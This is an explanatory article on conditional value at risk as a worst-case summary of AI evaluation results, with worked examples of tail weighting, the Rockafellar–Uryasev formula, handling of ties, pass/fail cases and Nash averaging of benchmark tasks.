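# Conditional value at risk as a worst-case weighting for AI evaluation results

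## Reducing many test results to one score

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of a system's worst results. The evaluator first chooses what share of the results counts as the worst, say 5% or 20%, and then averages only those. If a system has a CVaR of 0.15 over the worst fifth of its tests, it averaged 0.15 on the 20% of tests where it scored lowest. Mathematicians working on finance developed the measure around 2000 to measure how much a portfolio loses in bad conditions. Machine-learning researchers adopted it within a few years, and some language model evaluations now include it alongside the ordinary average.

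A scenario, or test case, is one situation in which an evaluator tests a system, such as a prompt, a game level, or an attacker. The evaluator may run the same scenario several times. Each scenario yields a score, which is better when higher, or a loss, which is worse when higher. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits an evaluation into selecting the items, scoring each one, and aggregating the scores. Accuracy is the result of using every item, marking each one 0 or 1, and taking the mean, but the evaluator could choose to aggregate the same scores another way.

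Suppose two systems, A and B, go through the same ten scenarios and receive scores between 0 and 1.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

If one system scored higher in every scenario, ranking the two would not require an aggregate. Here A scores higher in the first eight scenarios and much lower in the last two, so any ranking has to trade some scenarios off against others.

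Each scenario has a base weight before any such trade. With n scenarios this is usually 1/n, or 0.1 in the example, but an evaluator can choose other weights. In *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, Gotoh and Takeda (2004) describe equal weights and an alternative for data that fall into two classes, which gives each class half of the total weight however many examples it contains.

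### What the mean, the minimum and a quantile leave out

A's mean score is 0.76 and B's is 0.70, so A is the better system by this measure. A's mean is higher because its eight good results offset two very bad ones. The two bad results can't be detected from the mean alone, since a system that scored 0.76 in all ten scenarios would have the same mean.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly performance spreads over the subdomains of 19 language-model benchmarks, using models from five families. Evenness varied considerably, and the less even benchmarks were more likely to produce aggregate scores that overstated a model's broad competence. The weaknesses an average hides matter more when a model is heavily used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people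 query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur.

The mean is a sensible summary when a right answer in one scenario makes up for a wrong answer in another, as with quiz questions. But if a score of 0.10 means that the model recommended a dangerous dose to a patient, good answers to other patients do not offset it. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, argue that whoever operates the model should choose between average-case and worst-case performance. In their example, the operator is a doctor, and the engineer who trained the model may never learn what the doctor would have chosen.

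Taking only the worst score gives 0.10 for A and 0.55 for B, which reverses the ranking, but it ignores the other nine results. If A's developers raised its score in scenario 9 from 0.20 to 0.90, its minimum would still be 0.10. Gotoh and Takeda encountered the same problem in classification, where a criterion based only on the lowest-scoring data point ignores every other misclassified point. One mislabelled test or unlucky run can also determine the minimum, and adding scenarios can lower it but never raise it.

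Value at risk (VaR) is the quantile at which the worst fraction of results begins. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, distinguish the minimum loss in a portfolio's worst 5% of cases, which VaR gives, from the average loss in those cases. Most people would rather know the average. Two portfolios can have the same VaR and very different losses beyond it. In the example, if the worst fifth begins at the second-lowest score, the quantile is 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B. If A's score in scenario 10 then fell from 0.10 to zero, its quantile would still be 0.20.

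With a short list of results, the quantile may not be unique. Exactly a fifth of A's scores lie at or below 0.20, and the same fifth lie at or below any cutoff between 0.20 and the next score up, 0.85. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes the lower quantile, which is 0.20 here, from the upper quantile, which is 0.85, and defines VaR as the upper one. For B the two values are 0.60 and 0.65. So B is far ahead on the lower quantile but A is far ahead on the upper one, and few readers of a benchmark table would think to check which was used.

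### CVaR and the tail fraction

CVaR answers the second question. It averages the worst results, and its one parameter, the tail fraction α, sets the share of all results included. With α = 0.2 and ten equally weighted scenarios, it averages the two lowest scores, so A's CVaR is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15 and B's is (0.55 + 0.60)/2 = 0.575. Neither figure depends on the choice of quantile. If A's lowest score fell to zero, its CVaR would drop to 0.10.

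| Summary of the ten scores | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.55 | B |
| Lower quantile at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |
| Upper quantile at 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | A |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.575 | B |

CVaR equals the mean at α = 1, where the tail contains every result. With ten equally weighted scenarios, it equals the minimum at α = 0.1 or below. The ranking of A and B must change somewhere between these extremes. B is slightly ahead over the worst six scenarios, with 0.650 against 0.642, but A is ahead over the worst seven, with 0.679 against 0.664. A claim that B is better "in the worst cases" therefore means little unless the evaluator says how many cases it covers.

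*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR as the average return in the worst α-fraction of runs. That fraction often ends partway through a group of runs with the same return, so the definition counts only as much of the group as it takes to fill the fraction. In the paper's example, a system returns 0 with probability 0.04, 0.5 with probability 0.08 and 1 otherwise, for a mean return of 0.92. The worst 10% of runs consists of all the zeros (4% of runs) and enough of the 0.5s to make up the remaining 6%, and the average return over that tail is 0.3.

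Ties also need care, because averaging every score at or below the cutoff can include more than the share of results the evaluator asked for. For B at α = 0.4, the four lowest scores average 0.625. The fourth is 0.70, and two more scenarios share that score, so averaging everything at or below 0.70 includes six results and gives 0.65. Acerbi and Tasche call this average the tail conditional expectation. It equals CVaR for continuous distributions, but can differ from it on test results, which are discrete and have many ties.

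A and B are invented, and their scores exaggerate how much the choice of summary usually matters. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) gave eleven real language models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of them also among the eleven, judged the answers, and their judgements were converted into a loss for each prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same mean loss, 0.46 and 0.45. Over the worst 5% of prompts their losses averaged 3.50 and 3.78, so Claude had the slightly better mean but the slightly worse tail. *SHARP* argues from cases like this that averages hide severe failures, but these two are the only pair among the eleven whose order differs between the mean and the tail. On these prompts, CVaR mostly reproduced the ranking by mean loss, but it also showed how bad the worst answers were.

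### Two ways of writing the same tail

Papers on CVaR define its level in two ways. Acerbi and Tasche use the share of worst cases, so the worst 5% is α = 0.05, and Bourigault and colleagues do the same. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use the probability β of staying out of the tail, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so the worst 5% is β = 0.95. They also use α for the VaR threshold itself. Abhishek and colleagues follow Rockafellar and Uryasev's convention and write both CVaR0.95 and CVaR95. *DARC* (2026), on choosing among a language model's candidate answers, reports CVaR over prompts with a subscript of 10%.

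Mixing up the two conventions produces a large error. System A's CVaR over the worst 5% of results is 0.10, its minimum. Someone who mistook 0.95 for the tail fraction would average the worst 95% of results and get 0.75, almost the mean. The mistake is easy to miss because 0.75 looks like a reasonable result.

The sign convention also varies. Finance papers mostly work with losses, where the bad tail is the high one, while evaluators mostly work with scores, where it is the low one. Gotoh and Takeda turn a score into a loss by changing its sign. For scores between 0 and 1, subtracting from 1 is often more readable, and makes A's loss over its worst fifth 0.85 and B's 0.425. The ranking is the same in every version, but the inequality between CVaR and VaR reverses. For losses, CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a portfolio with a low CVaR must also have a low VaR, as Rockafellar and Uryasev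 observe. For scores, CVaR is never larger than VaR, so a high CVaR guarantees a high VaR.

Here α is the share of worst results that CVaR averages. CVaR is computed on scores rather than losses, so a higher value is better. A paper's CVaR95 on losses corresponds to α = 0.05.

### From portfolios to language models

By the late 1990s VaR was the standard measure of risk at banks. In 1997 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath asked, in a short article called *Thinking Coherently*, what properties any sensible measure of risk should have. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four such properties and called measures that satisfy them "coherent". VaR fails one of the four, because the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Acerbi and Tasche later described the following four years as an impasse,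 because everybody used VaR, which was not coherent, and practitioners knew of no coherent measure as simple and widely applicable.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's paper is dated 5 September 1999, and the *Journal of Risk* version appeared in 2000. They acknowledged that the idea of averaging the tail already existed, listing Mean Excess Loss, Mean Shortfall and Tail VaR as existing names for CVaR and mentioning similar measures in earlier work on stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with random data. They contributed a way to compute with it. They showed that an investor can find the portfolio with the lowest CVaR without working out its VaR first, and that with a finite set of sampled market outcomes the problem can reduce to linear programming, for which fast software already existed.

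For simplicity, the 1999 text assumed that the loss distribution has no jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, removed that restriction, noting that models built from scenarios and finite samples are common in practice. A test suite is a finite sample, so an AI evaluator needs the later definition.

Acerbi and Tasche reached the same quantity from the statistical side. Their May 2001 paper starts by sorting the results and averaging the worst fraction α of them. They called this average expected shortfall and proved in the 2002 paper that it equals CVaR. They preferred their own name because "conditional value at risk" suggested the tail conditional expectation, the shortcut that goes wrong when results are tied, but CVaR became the usual name in machine learning. The same quantity is also called average value at risk or superquantile.

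CVaR was used in machine learning as early as 2004, when Gotoh and Takeda proposed a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of data points by minimising the CVaR of the points' losses. A point's loss is high if it lies close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. In *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, Takeda and Sugiyama (2008) proved that an extended version of an existing classifier, the ν-support vector machine, minimises CVaR, with its parameter ν as the tail fraction. The original "hard-margin" support vector machine corresponds to the minimum because it depends only on the worst training example. Takeda and Sugiyama saw the larger tail as an advantage because it makes the classifier less sensitive to one outlier.

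CVaR was applied to sequential decisions later than to portfolios because sequential decisions raise an extra difficulty. An investor's choice of portfolio does not change how the market moves, but a game-playing program's choices change which situations it meets next. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived a formula for improving CVaR in such cases from sampled runs, and used it to train a Tetris controller. In the same year, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), working on a closely related problem in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, still called CVaR "a relatively new risk measure". By 2026, CVaR was being used to train language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to serve a range of CVaR levels, so people can choose the tail fraction when they use it.

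## How CVaR weights the worst results

At α = 0.2, the CVaR of scores from ten equally weighted scenarios is the average of the lowest two. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter is two and a half scenarios. To count the half, the evaluator treats CVaR as a weighted average of all ten scores, giving the worst scenarios as much weight as a cap allows and the best scenarios none.

With n scenarios and equal base weights, the cap on each scenario's weight is 1/(αn). The evaluator sorts the scenarios from lowest to highest score and gives each one the weight 1/(αn) until another full weight would push the total above 1. The next scenario, at the boundary of the tail, gets the remaining weight, and every scenario after it gets zero.

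For ten scenarios and α = 0.25, the cap is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The two worst scenarios each get a weight of 0.4, and the third worst gets the remaining 0.2. Systems A and B both did worst in scenarios 10, 9 and 8, so the same three scenarios receive all the weight for both. In general, each system's weights depend on its own worst scenarios.

| Scenario | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at α = 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
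| System A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| System B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

A's CVaR is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.29, and B's is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.59. A's CVaR is nearly double its value of 0.15 at α = 0.2 because its tail now includes half of a good result.

Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α, which helps us picture the half scenario. If we draw the sorted scores as a staircase with steps 1/n wide, CVaR is the average height over the first α of the staircase's width. For A, the first quarter of the width contains the whole steps at 0.10 and 0.20 and half of the step at 0.85.

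Finding the worst-case weights takes little computation. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a 2022 survey, treats it as essentially a sorting problem, which takes on the order of n ln n operations for n scenarios. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Superquantiles at Work* that a full sort isn't necessary, because a selection algorithm can find the quantile in time proportional to n.

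### Why no other weights give a lower score

Sort-and-fill produces the lowest weighted average that is possible under the cap. To see this, imagine an adversary who wants the system to look as bad as possible and can choose the weights. Write sᵢ for the score in scenario i and wᵢ for its weight. The adversary's problem is to

minimise Σ wᵢsᵢ

subject to wᵢ ≥ 0, Σ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≤ 1/(αn).

This is a linear programme because the objective and the constraints are linear in the weights. Some papers use it as the definition of CVaR. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) does so for losses, where the adversary maximises. Laguel and colleagues identify it as a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of fixed capacity with divisible goods, such as flour and saffron. The best method is to take all the available stock of the good worth most per kilo, then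 move on to the next until the bag is full. Here the capacity is the total weight of 1, and the stock of each good is the cap on each result's weight.

An exchange argument proves that the policy works. Suppose a set of weights satisfies the constraints, but scenario i is below its cap while scenario j has a higher score and positive weight. The adversary can then move an amount ε from j to i. The weights still sum to 1, and the other constraints still hold if ε is no larger than either wⱼ or the room left under i's cap. The move lowers the weighted score by ε(sⱼ − sᵢ), which is positive, so the original weights were not the worst possible. With A, for instance, the adversary could start from equal weights and a score of 0.76. Moving 0.1 from scenario 1 to scenario 10 lowers the score by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.085.

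No such move is possible from the worst weights, which exist because the constraints confine the weights to a closed and bounded set. So if a scenario has any weight, every lower-scoring scenario must already be at the cap. Apart from ties, only the sort-and-fill weights meet this condition.

Weight can move between scenarios with the same score without changing the result. Laguel and colleagues describe all the solutions. Scenarios below the boundary score get the full cap, those above it get zero, and those at the boundary split the remaining weight in any way that respects the cap. For B at α = 0.4, where the cap is 0.25, the three lowest scenarios get 0.75 in total, and the remaining 0.25 can go to any one of the three scenarios tied at 0.70 or be split equally among them. An evaluator who publishes a list of the "worst scenarios" with the score should therefore explain how the list handles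 ties.

The weights also show how much a change in each result would change CVaR. If A's developers raised its score in scenario 9 from 0.20 to 0.25, its CVaR at α = 0.25 would rise by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The same improvement in scenario 1 would have no effect.

The cap therefore limits the influence of any one result. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, needed such a limit to study how a model can learn from personal records without revealing any one of them. He proves that, for losses between 0 and B, changing one record moves CVaR by at most B/(αn), or by at most B if αn is less than 1. No smaller bound is possible, since a single loss of B among zeros reaches it. For scores between 0 and 1, one scenario out of ten can move CVaR at α = 0.25 by up to 0.4, the mean by up to 0.1, and the minimum by up to 1.

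### What the cap allows

The adversary can give each scenario at most 1/α times its base weight. At α = 0.25 it can make any scenario up to four times as common as in the test suite, and at α = 0.05 up to twenty times. Mathematicians call this the dual representation of CVaR. It also holds for continuous distributions, where 1/α limits the ratio of the new probability density to the old one. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) describes optimising CVaR as guarding against distribution shifts in which any part of the data can gain weight up to that limit.

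Suppose that users bring the same ten kinds of situation in different proportions, and that A performs in each as it did in the test. A's average score then can't fall below its CVaR of 0.29, as long as no situation is more than four times as common as it was in the test. This guarantee doesn't cover situations that the test suite left out, because their base weight is zero and multiplying it by four doesn't change it.

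Laguel and colleagues use the same limit in federated learning, where many phones train one model together without pooling their data. A new user's data may resemble a mixture of the training phones' data in unusual proportions. The developer chooses a "conformity level" c and trains the model for every mixture in which no phone's share exceeds 1/c times its share in training. This is CVaR over phones, with c as the tail fraction.

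The cap also explains why CVaR equals the mean when α = 1 and the minimum when α is 1/n or less. At α = 1, the cap is 1/n, so all n weights must equal 1/n to sum to 1. When α is 1/n or less, the cap is at least 1, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. In between, a smaller α gives the adversary more freedom, so CVaR can only fall or stay the same. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR also changes continuously with α.

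### Unequal base weights

The exchange argument also works when scenarios have different caps. If scenario i has base weight pᵢ, its cap is pᵢ/α, and the evaluator again assigns weight up to each cap, starting with the lowest score. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave the equivalent procedure for losses in 2002.

Base weights can matter as much as scores. Suppose scenarios 9 and 10 each make up 2% of real use and the other eight make up 12% each. At α = 0.25, the caps are 0.08 for the two rare scenarios and 0.48 for the rest. Scenarios 10 and 9 get 0.08 each, scenario 8 gets 0.48, and the remaining 0.36 goes to the scenario with the next-lowest score, which is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B.

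| CVaR at α = 0.25 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base weights | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Scenarios 9 and 10 at 2% each | 0.756 | 0.656 |

The ranking has reversed, although no score has changed. A's two failures now account for only 4% of the base weight, and the rest of its worst quarter is good results. Repeating a scenario in a test suite has the same effect as raising its base weight, so a suite with many near-copies of one prompt has unequal base weights even if its designers didn't intend them.

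Rockafellar and Uryasev note that CVaR equals the worst outcome when that outcome alone has a probability greater than the tail fraction. They expected this to happen in multi-stage planning problems, where the first stage may have only a few scenarios.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The formula in Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper on CVaR gives the same number without sorting or weights. They wrote it for losses, as a minimum. Changing the signs turns it into a maximum for scores:

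CVaR = max over t of [ t − (1/(αn)) Σ max(t − sᵢ, 0) ]

Here t is a threshold score. The sum adds up how far each score falls short of t, and scores above t contribute nothing. Raising t increases the first term but also increases the shortfalls, so the best t strikes a balance between them. At t = 0.85, only A's two lowest scores fall short, by 0.75 and 0.65. With 1/(αn) = 0.4, the expression is 0.85 − 0.4 × 1.40 = 0.29, which matches the weighted average. The other thresholds give less:

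| Threshold t | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for A at α = 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Trying the scores themselves as thresholds is enough, because the expression is a straight line between neighbouring scores. Its slope there is 1 − k/(αn), where k is the number of scores below t. For A, the slope is 0.2 when two scores lie below t and −0.2 when three do, so the expression peaks at the third-lowest score, which is the boundary scenario's score.

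At α = 0.2 the slope is zero between 0.20 and 0.85, and every threshold in that range gives A's CVaR of 0.15. The ends of the range are A's lower and upper quantiles, and Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the best thresholds always run from one quantile to the other. The choice of quantile therefore has no effect on CVaR, although it reverses the ranking of A and B by VaR. CVaR is the maximum value, and VaR is a threshold that gives it. Rockafellar and Uryasev attribute the difference in how the two measures behave to a general fact about optimisation: the best value usually responds more smoothly to changes in the problem than the place where it occurs.

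Linear programming duality explains why a maximum over thresholds equals a minimum over weights. Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual, which puts a price on each constraint. Let t be the price on the condition that the weights sum to 1, and let uᵢ be the price on scenario i's cap. The dual of the adversary's problem is to

maximise t − (1/(αn)) Σ uᵢ

subject to uᵢ ≥ t − sᵢ and uᵢ ≥ 0.

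Raising uᵢ lowers the total, so the best choice for a given t is the smallest value allowed, max(t − sᵢ, 0). Substituting this value gives the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. By duality theory, a linear programme with a finite solution has the same optimal value as its dual.

In this case a few lines of algebra prove the equality without the general theorem. Because the weights sum to 1,

Σ wᵢsᵢ = t − Σ wᵢ(t − sᵢ).

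Replacing each t − sᵢ with max(t − sᵢ, 0) cannot raise the right-hand side. Replacing each weight with the cap cannot raise it either, and gives the expression in the formula. So for every threshold t, the formula's value is at most the weighted average under any weights the adversary could choose. The two values are equal when every scenario scoring below t has the full cap and every scenario scoring above t has no weight. The sort-and-fill weights satisfy both conditions if t is the boundary score.

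This also makes a reported CVaR easy to check, because any permissible weights give a value at or above the true CVaR and any threshold gives a value at or below it. If someone reports 0.29 for A, the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 show that the true value is no higher, and the threshold 0.85 shows that it is no lower.

For one fixed system, sort-and-fill is usually simpler. The formula is more useful for choosing between systems or portfolios, because the search for the best option can include t as one more variable. Laguel and colleagues apply the same duality argument to a smoothed version of CVaR, whose weights change gradually when two scenarios swap places in the order. Without smoothing, the weights can shift abruptly, which causes difficulties for gradient-based training.

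### Why averaging everything beyond the quantile goes wrong

Many papers still define CVaR as the average of all results beyond the quantile, although this shortcut can give the wrong figure for a finite list of scores. Curi and colleagues, for example, give this definition before introducing the capped weights.

Rockafellar and Uryasev distinguish two versions of this average, depending on whether it includes results equal to the quantile. A's quantile at α = 0.25 is 0.85. The 20% of scenarios with scores strictly below 0.85 average 0.15, and the 30% with scores at or below 0.85 average 0.383. CVaR for the worst 25% is 0.29. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR never lies outside the range between the two averages. It is a weighted average of the quantile and the average of the scores strictly below it, here 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15. They remark that this seems surprising, because neither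 of those quantities behaves well as a measure of risk.

Ties make the error worse, as Acerbi and Tasche show with an example about bonds. To put numbers on it, suppose a bond has a 3% chance of defaulting and losing 100, and α is 0.05. Defaults make up only 3% of outcomes, so the quantile is a loss of zero. Every outcome is at least that bad, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives 3, the expected loss. CVaR averages only the worst 5%, made up of the 3% that are defaults and another 2% with zero loss, and gives 3/0.05 = 60.

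Suppose a second bond has the same risk but never defaults at the same time as the first. The pair has a 6% chance of losing 100, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all defaults and both methods give 100. The shortcut therefore assigns a risk of 3 to each bond but 100 to the pair. CVaR assigns 60 to each bond and 100 to the pair, which is less than the sum of 120, as one would expect from diversification.

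The shortcut's result also jumps when α changes slightly. For A, averaging every result at or below the lower quantile gives 0.15 at α = 0.20 but 0.383 at α = 0.21, because the average then includes scenario 8 at full weight. CVaR rises only from 0.15 to 0.183.

Acerbi and Tasche's definition corrects the shortcut by subtracting the part of the sum that lies outside the tail. For A at α = 0.25, the evaluator adds up the three scores at or below 0.85, subtracts half of 0.85 because half of the scenario with that score lies outside the tail, and divides by 2.5. This gives (1.15 − 0.425)/2.5 = 0.29.

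Rounding is a separate source of error. For finite datasets, Curi and colleagues round αn down to a whole number k and set the cap at 1/k. This makes almost no difference in a large training set, but with ten scenarios and α = 0.25, it rounds αn from 2.5 down to 2 and lowers A's score from 0.29 to 0.15. An evaluator with a small test suite can avoid this by choosing α so that αn is a whole number. CVaR is then the average of the αn lowest scores, and it doesn't matter which of several tied scenarios the average includes.

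### Pass/fail results

Many evaluations mark each scenario as a pass or a fail, so that every score is 1 or 0 and ties are everywhere. Let f be the failure rate, so that fn of the n scenarios are failures. The adversary puts weight on these first. At the cap of 1/(αn) each, they can hold fn/(αn) = f/α of the total weight, or all of it if f is at least α. Any remaining weight falls on passes, which score 1. Therefore

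CVaR = max(0, 1 − f/α).

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the same answer. The expression it maximizes equals 1 − f/α at the threshold t = 1 and 0 at t = 0. It is linear between them, so its maximum is the larger of these two values. The result also holds for unequal base weights if f is the total base weight of the failures.

| Failure rate f | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
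| Mean score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Zhai and colleagues proved the equivalent formula for losses, min(1, f/α), and pointed out that a classifier with 90% accuracy has the worst possible CVaR at α = 0.1. Since the formula depends only on f and α, CVaR can't reverse a ranking by pass rate. It magnifies the differences between systems that fail less often than α and gives all the others a score of zero. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) explains that in training, if every available model makes errors often enough, they all have the same CVaR and all count as optimal. Reporting CVaR on pass/fail results alongside the pass rate adds no new information about the system.

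CVaR becomes informative again when scores can take values between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues get such scores by choosing one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. In their example, five classifiers are each 90% accurate, and at least four of the five are right on every data point. Each classifier alone has a CVaR loss of 1 at α = 0.1. The random mixture has an expected loss of at most 0.2 on each point, so its CVaR loss is 0.2, and its accuracy is still 90%.

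An evaluator can get fractional scores by running each scenario several times and recording the share of passes. Suppose two systems each fail 10% of their runs over ten scenarios. The first fails a tenth of the runs in every scenario, so it scores 0.9 in each, and its CVaR is 0.9 at any α. The second fails every run of one scenario and passes all the others, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is zero. If the evaluator had pooled all the runs into one list of passes and fails, both systems would have had a CVaR of zero at α = 0.1.

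## Choosing a system when an adversary sets the weights

Sort-and-fill finds the worst weights for one system. Choosing among several systems is harder because each has its own worst weights. The choice is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The evaluator picks a system and receives its weighted average score, while the adversary picks weights within the cap to minimize that score.

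If the evaluator must pick one system and the adversary then sets the weights, the best choice is the system with the highest CVaR. The evaluator can often do better by mixing, which means sending each system a randomly chosen share of the requests.

### A mixture that beats both of its parts

Suppose an evaluator tests systems X and Y in three scenarios with equal base weights, and the adversary can put a weight of at most 1/2 on any one scenario. Then α = 2/3, and each system's CVaR is the average of its two lowest scores.

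| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 5/9 of requests to X, 4/9 to Y | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.556 |

X is the better single system, but X and Y fail in different scenarios, so mixing them can raise the lowest scenario average above either system's. If a share p of requests goes to X, the averages in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1 + 0.9p, 0.9 − 0.7p and 0.6. Just below p = 5/9, scenarios 1 and 2 are the two lowest, and their average, 0.5 + 0.1p, rises with p. Above 5/9, scenarios 2 and 3 are the two lowest, and their average, 0.75 − 0.35p, falls as p rises. The best mixture sends 5/9 of requests to X and has a CVaR of 5/9.

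The adversary can also limit the evaluator to 5/9 by putting weights of 7/18, 1/2 and 1/9 on the three scenarios, because X, Y and every mixture of them then average exactly 5/9. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two players' best guarantees coincide in games like this one, as long as the evaluator can mix systems.

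With more systems, the evaluator can find the best mixture by linear programming. If pₖ is the share of requests sent to system k and sₖᵢ is that system's score in scenario i, the problem is to

maximise t − (1/(αn)) Σ uᵢ

subject to uᵢ ≥ t − Σ pₖsₖᵢ, uᵢ ≥ 0, pₖ ≥ 0 and Σ pₖ = 1.

This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the mixture's average score in place of a single system's score.

Changing the cap changes both players' choices:

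| Cap | Share sent to X | Guaranteed score | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | all | 0.60 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/9 | 0.556 | 7/18, 1/2, 1/9 |
| 1 (no cap) | 1/2 | 0.55 | 7/16, 9/16, 0 |

With a cap of 1/3, the adversary must weight the three scenarios equally, and X wins because it has the highest mean. Without a cap, the adversary puts no weight on scenario 3, and the best mixture is half and half. The cap of 1/2 stops the adversary from putting 9/16 of the weight on scenario 2, and some of the weight goes to scenario 3.

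The mixture's advantage depends on averaging within each scenario. A scenario 2 request still scores 0.2 whenever the mixture sends it to X. If the evaluator took the worst two-thirds of individual requests instead, the mixture would have a CVaR of 0.378, below X's 0.40. An operator who can recognise the scenario doesn't need to randomise. Sending scenario 1 to X and scenario 2 to Y gives scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.6, and a CVaR of 0.75.

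### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, the best-known use of such a game in AI evaluation. One player picks a distribution over AI agents and the other picks the hardest distribution over tasks, with no cap on the weight a task can receive. If the game has several equilibria, the method uses the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average score under the equilibrium task weights.

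They wanted a rating that wouldn't change when someone added redundant tasks to a benchmark. In their example, three agents take three tasks, and the evaluator then adds a slight variant of the third task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Mean of three | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
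| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

The variant reverses the ranking by mean, but with or without it, the adversary puts 23/33 of the weight on task 1 and 10/33 on task 3, so A and C have a Nash average of 85.06 and B has 85. If the evaluator added an exact copy of task 3, the copy and the original would share the 10/33.

B ranks last under Nash averaging, despite having the best minimum of the three and the best CVaR at α = 2/3, because Nash averaging applies one set of weights to every agent, whereas CVaR lets the adversary choose new weights for each. A mixture of 20/33 A and 13/33 C averages at least 85.06 on every task, slightly better than B, so the best mixture leaves B out. B is still the best choice for an operator who can deploy only one agent and cares about its worst tasks.

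Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place. They concluded that the better-than-human averages in the literature came from a benchmark with too many games that suited the AI agents of the time. The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every agent with a share in the equilibrium mixture gets the same rating, as X and Y did above. It shows that the human player was hard to replace on some of the games the adversary chose.

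The method's equilibrium can also change abruptly when the data change slightly, which Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate with a three-agent game. As one agent gradually improves, the equilibrium jumps from an even split between two agents to the improving agent alone. The value of the game changes smoothly, so an old mixture remains nearly optimal after a small change in the data, but a published list of the "important" agents or tasks may no longer be correct. They also call Nash "a harsh master" and acknowledge that the method takes control of the task weights away from the user.

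### Rankings that rest on a few tasks

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) ran Nash averaging on eight agents and 54 Atari games. The adversary put all its weight on Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture, leaving the other 50 games with none, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that acts at random, the adversary again used four games, but only Breakout was among them both times. The human replaced one of the four agents in the tie.

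These results used scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 in each game. On raw scores, the adversary would have put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent's score is below −10,000.

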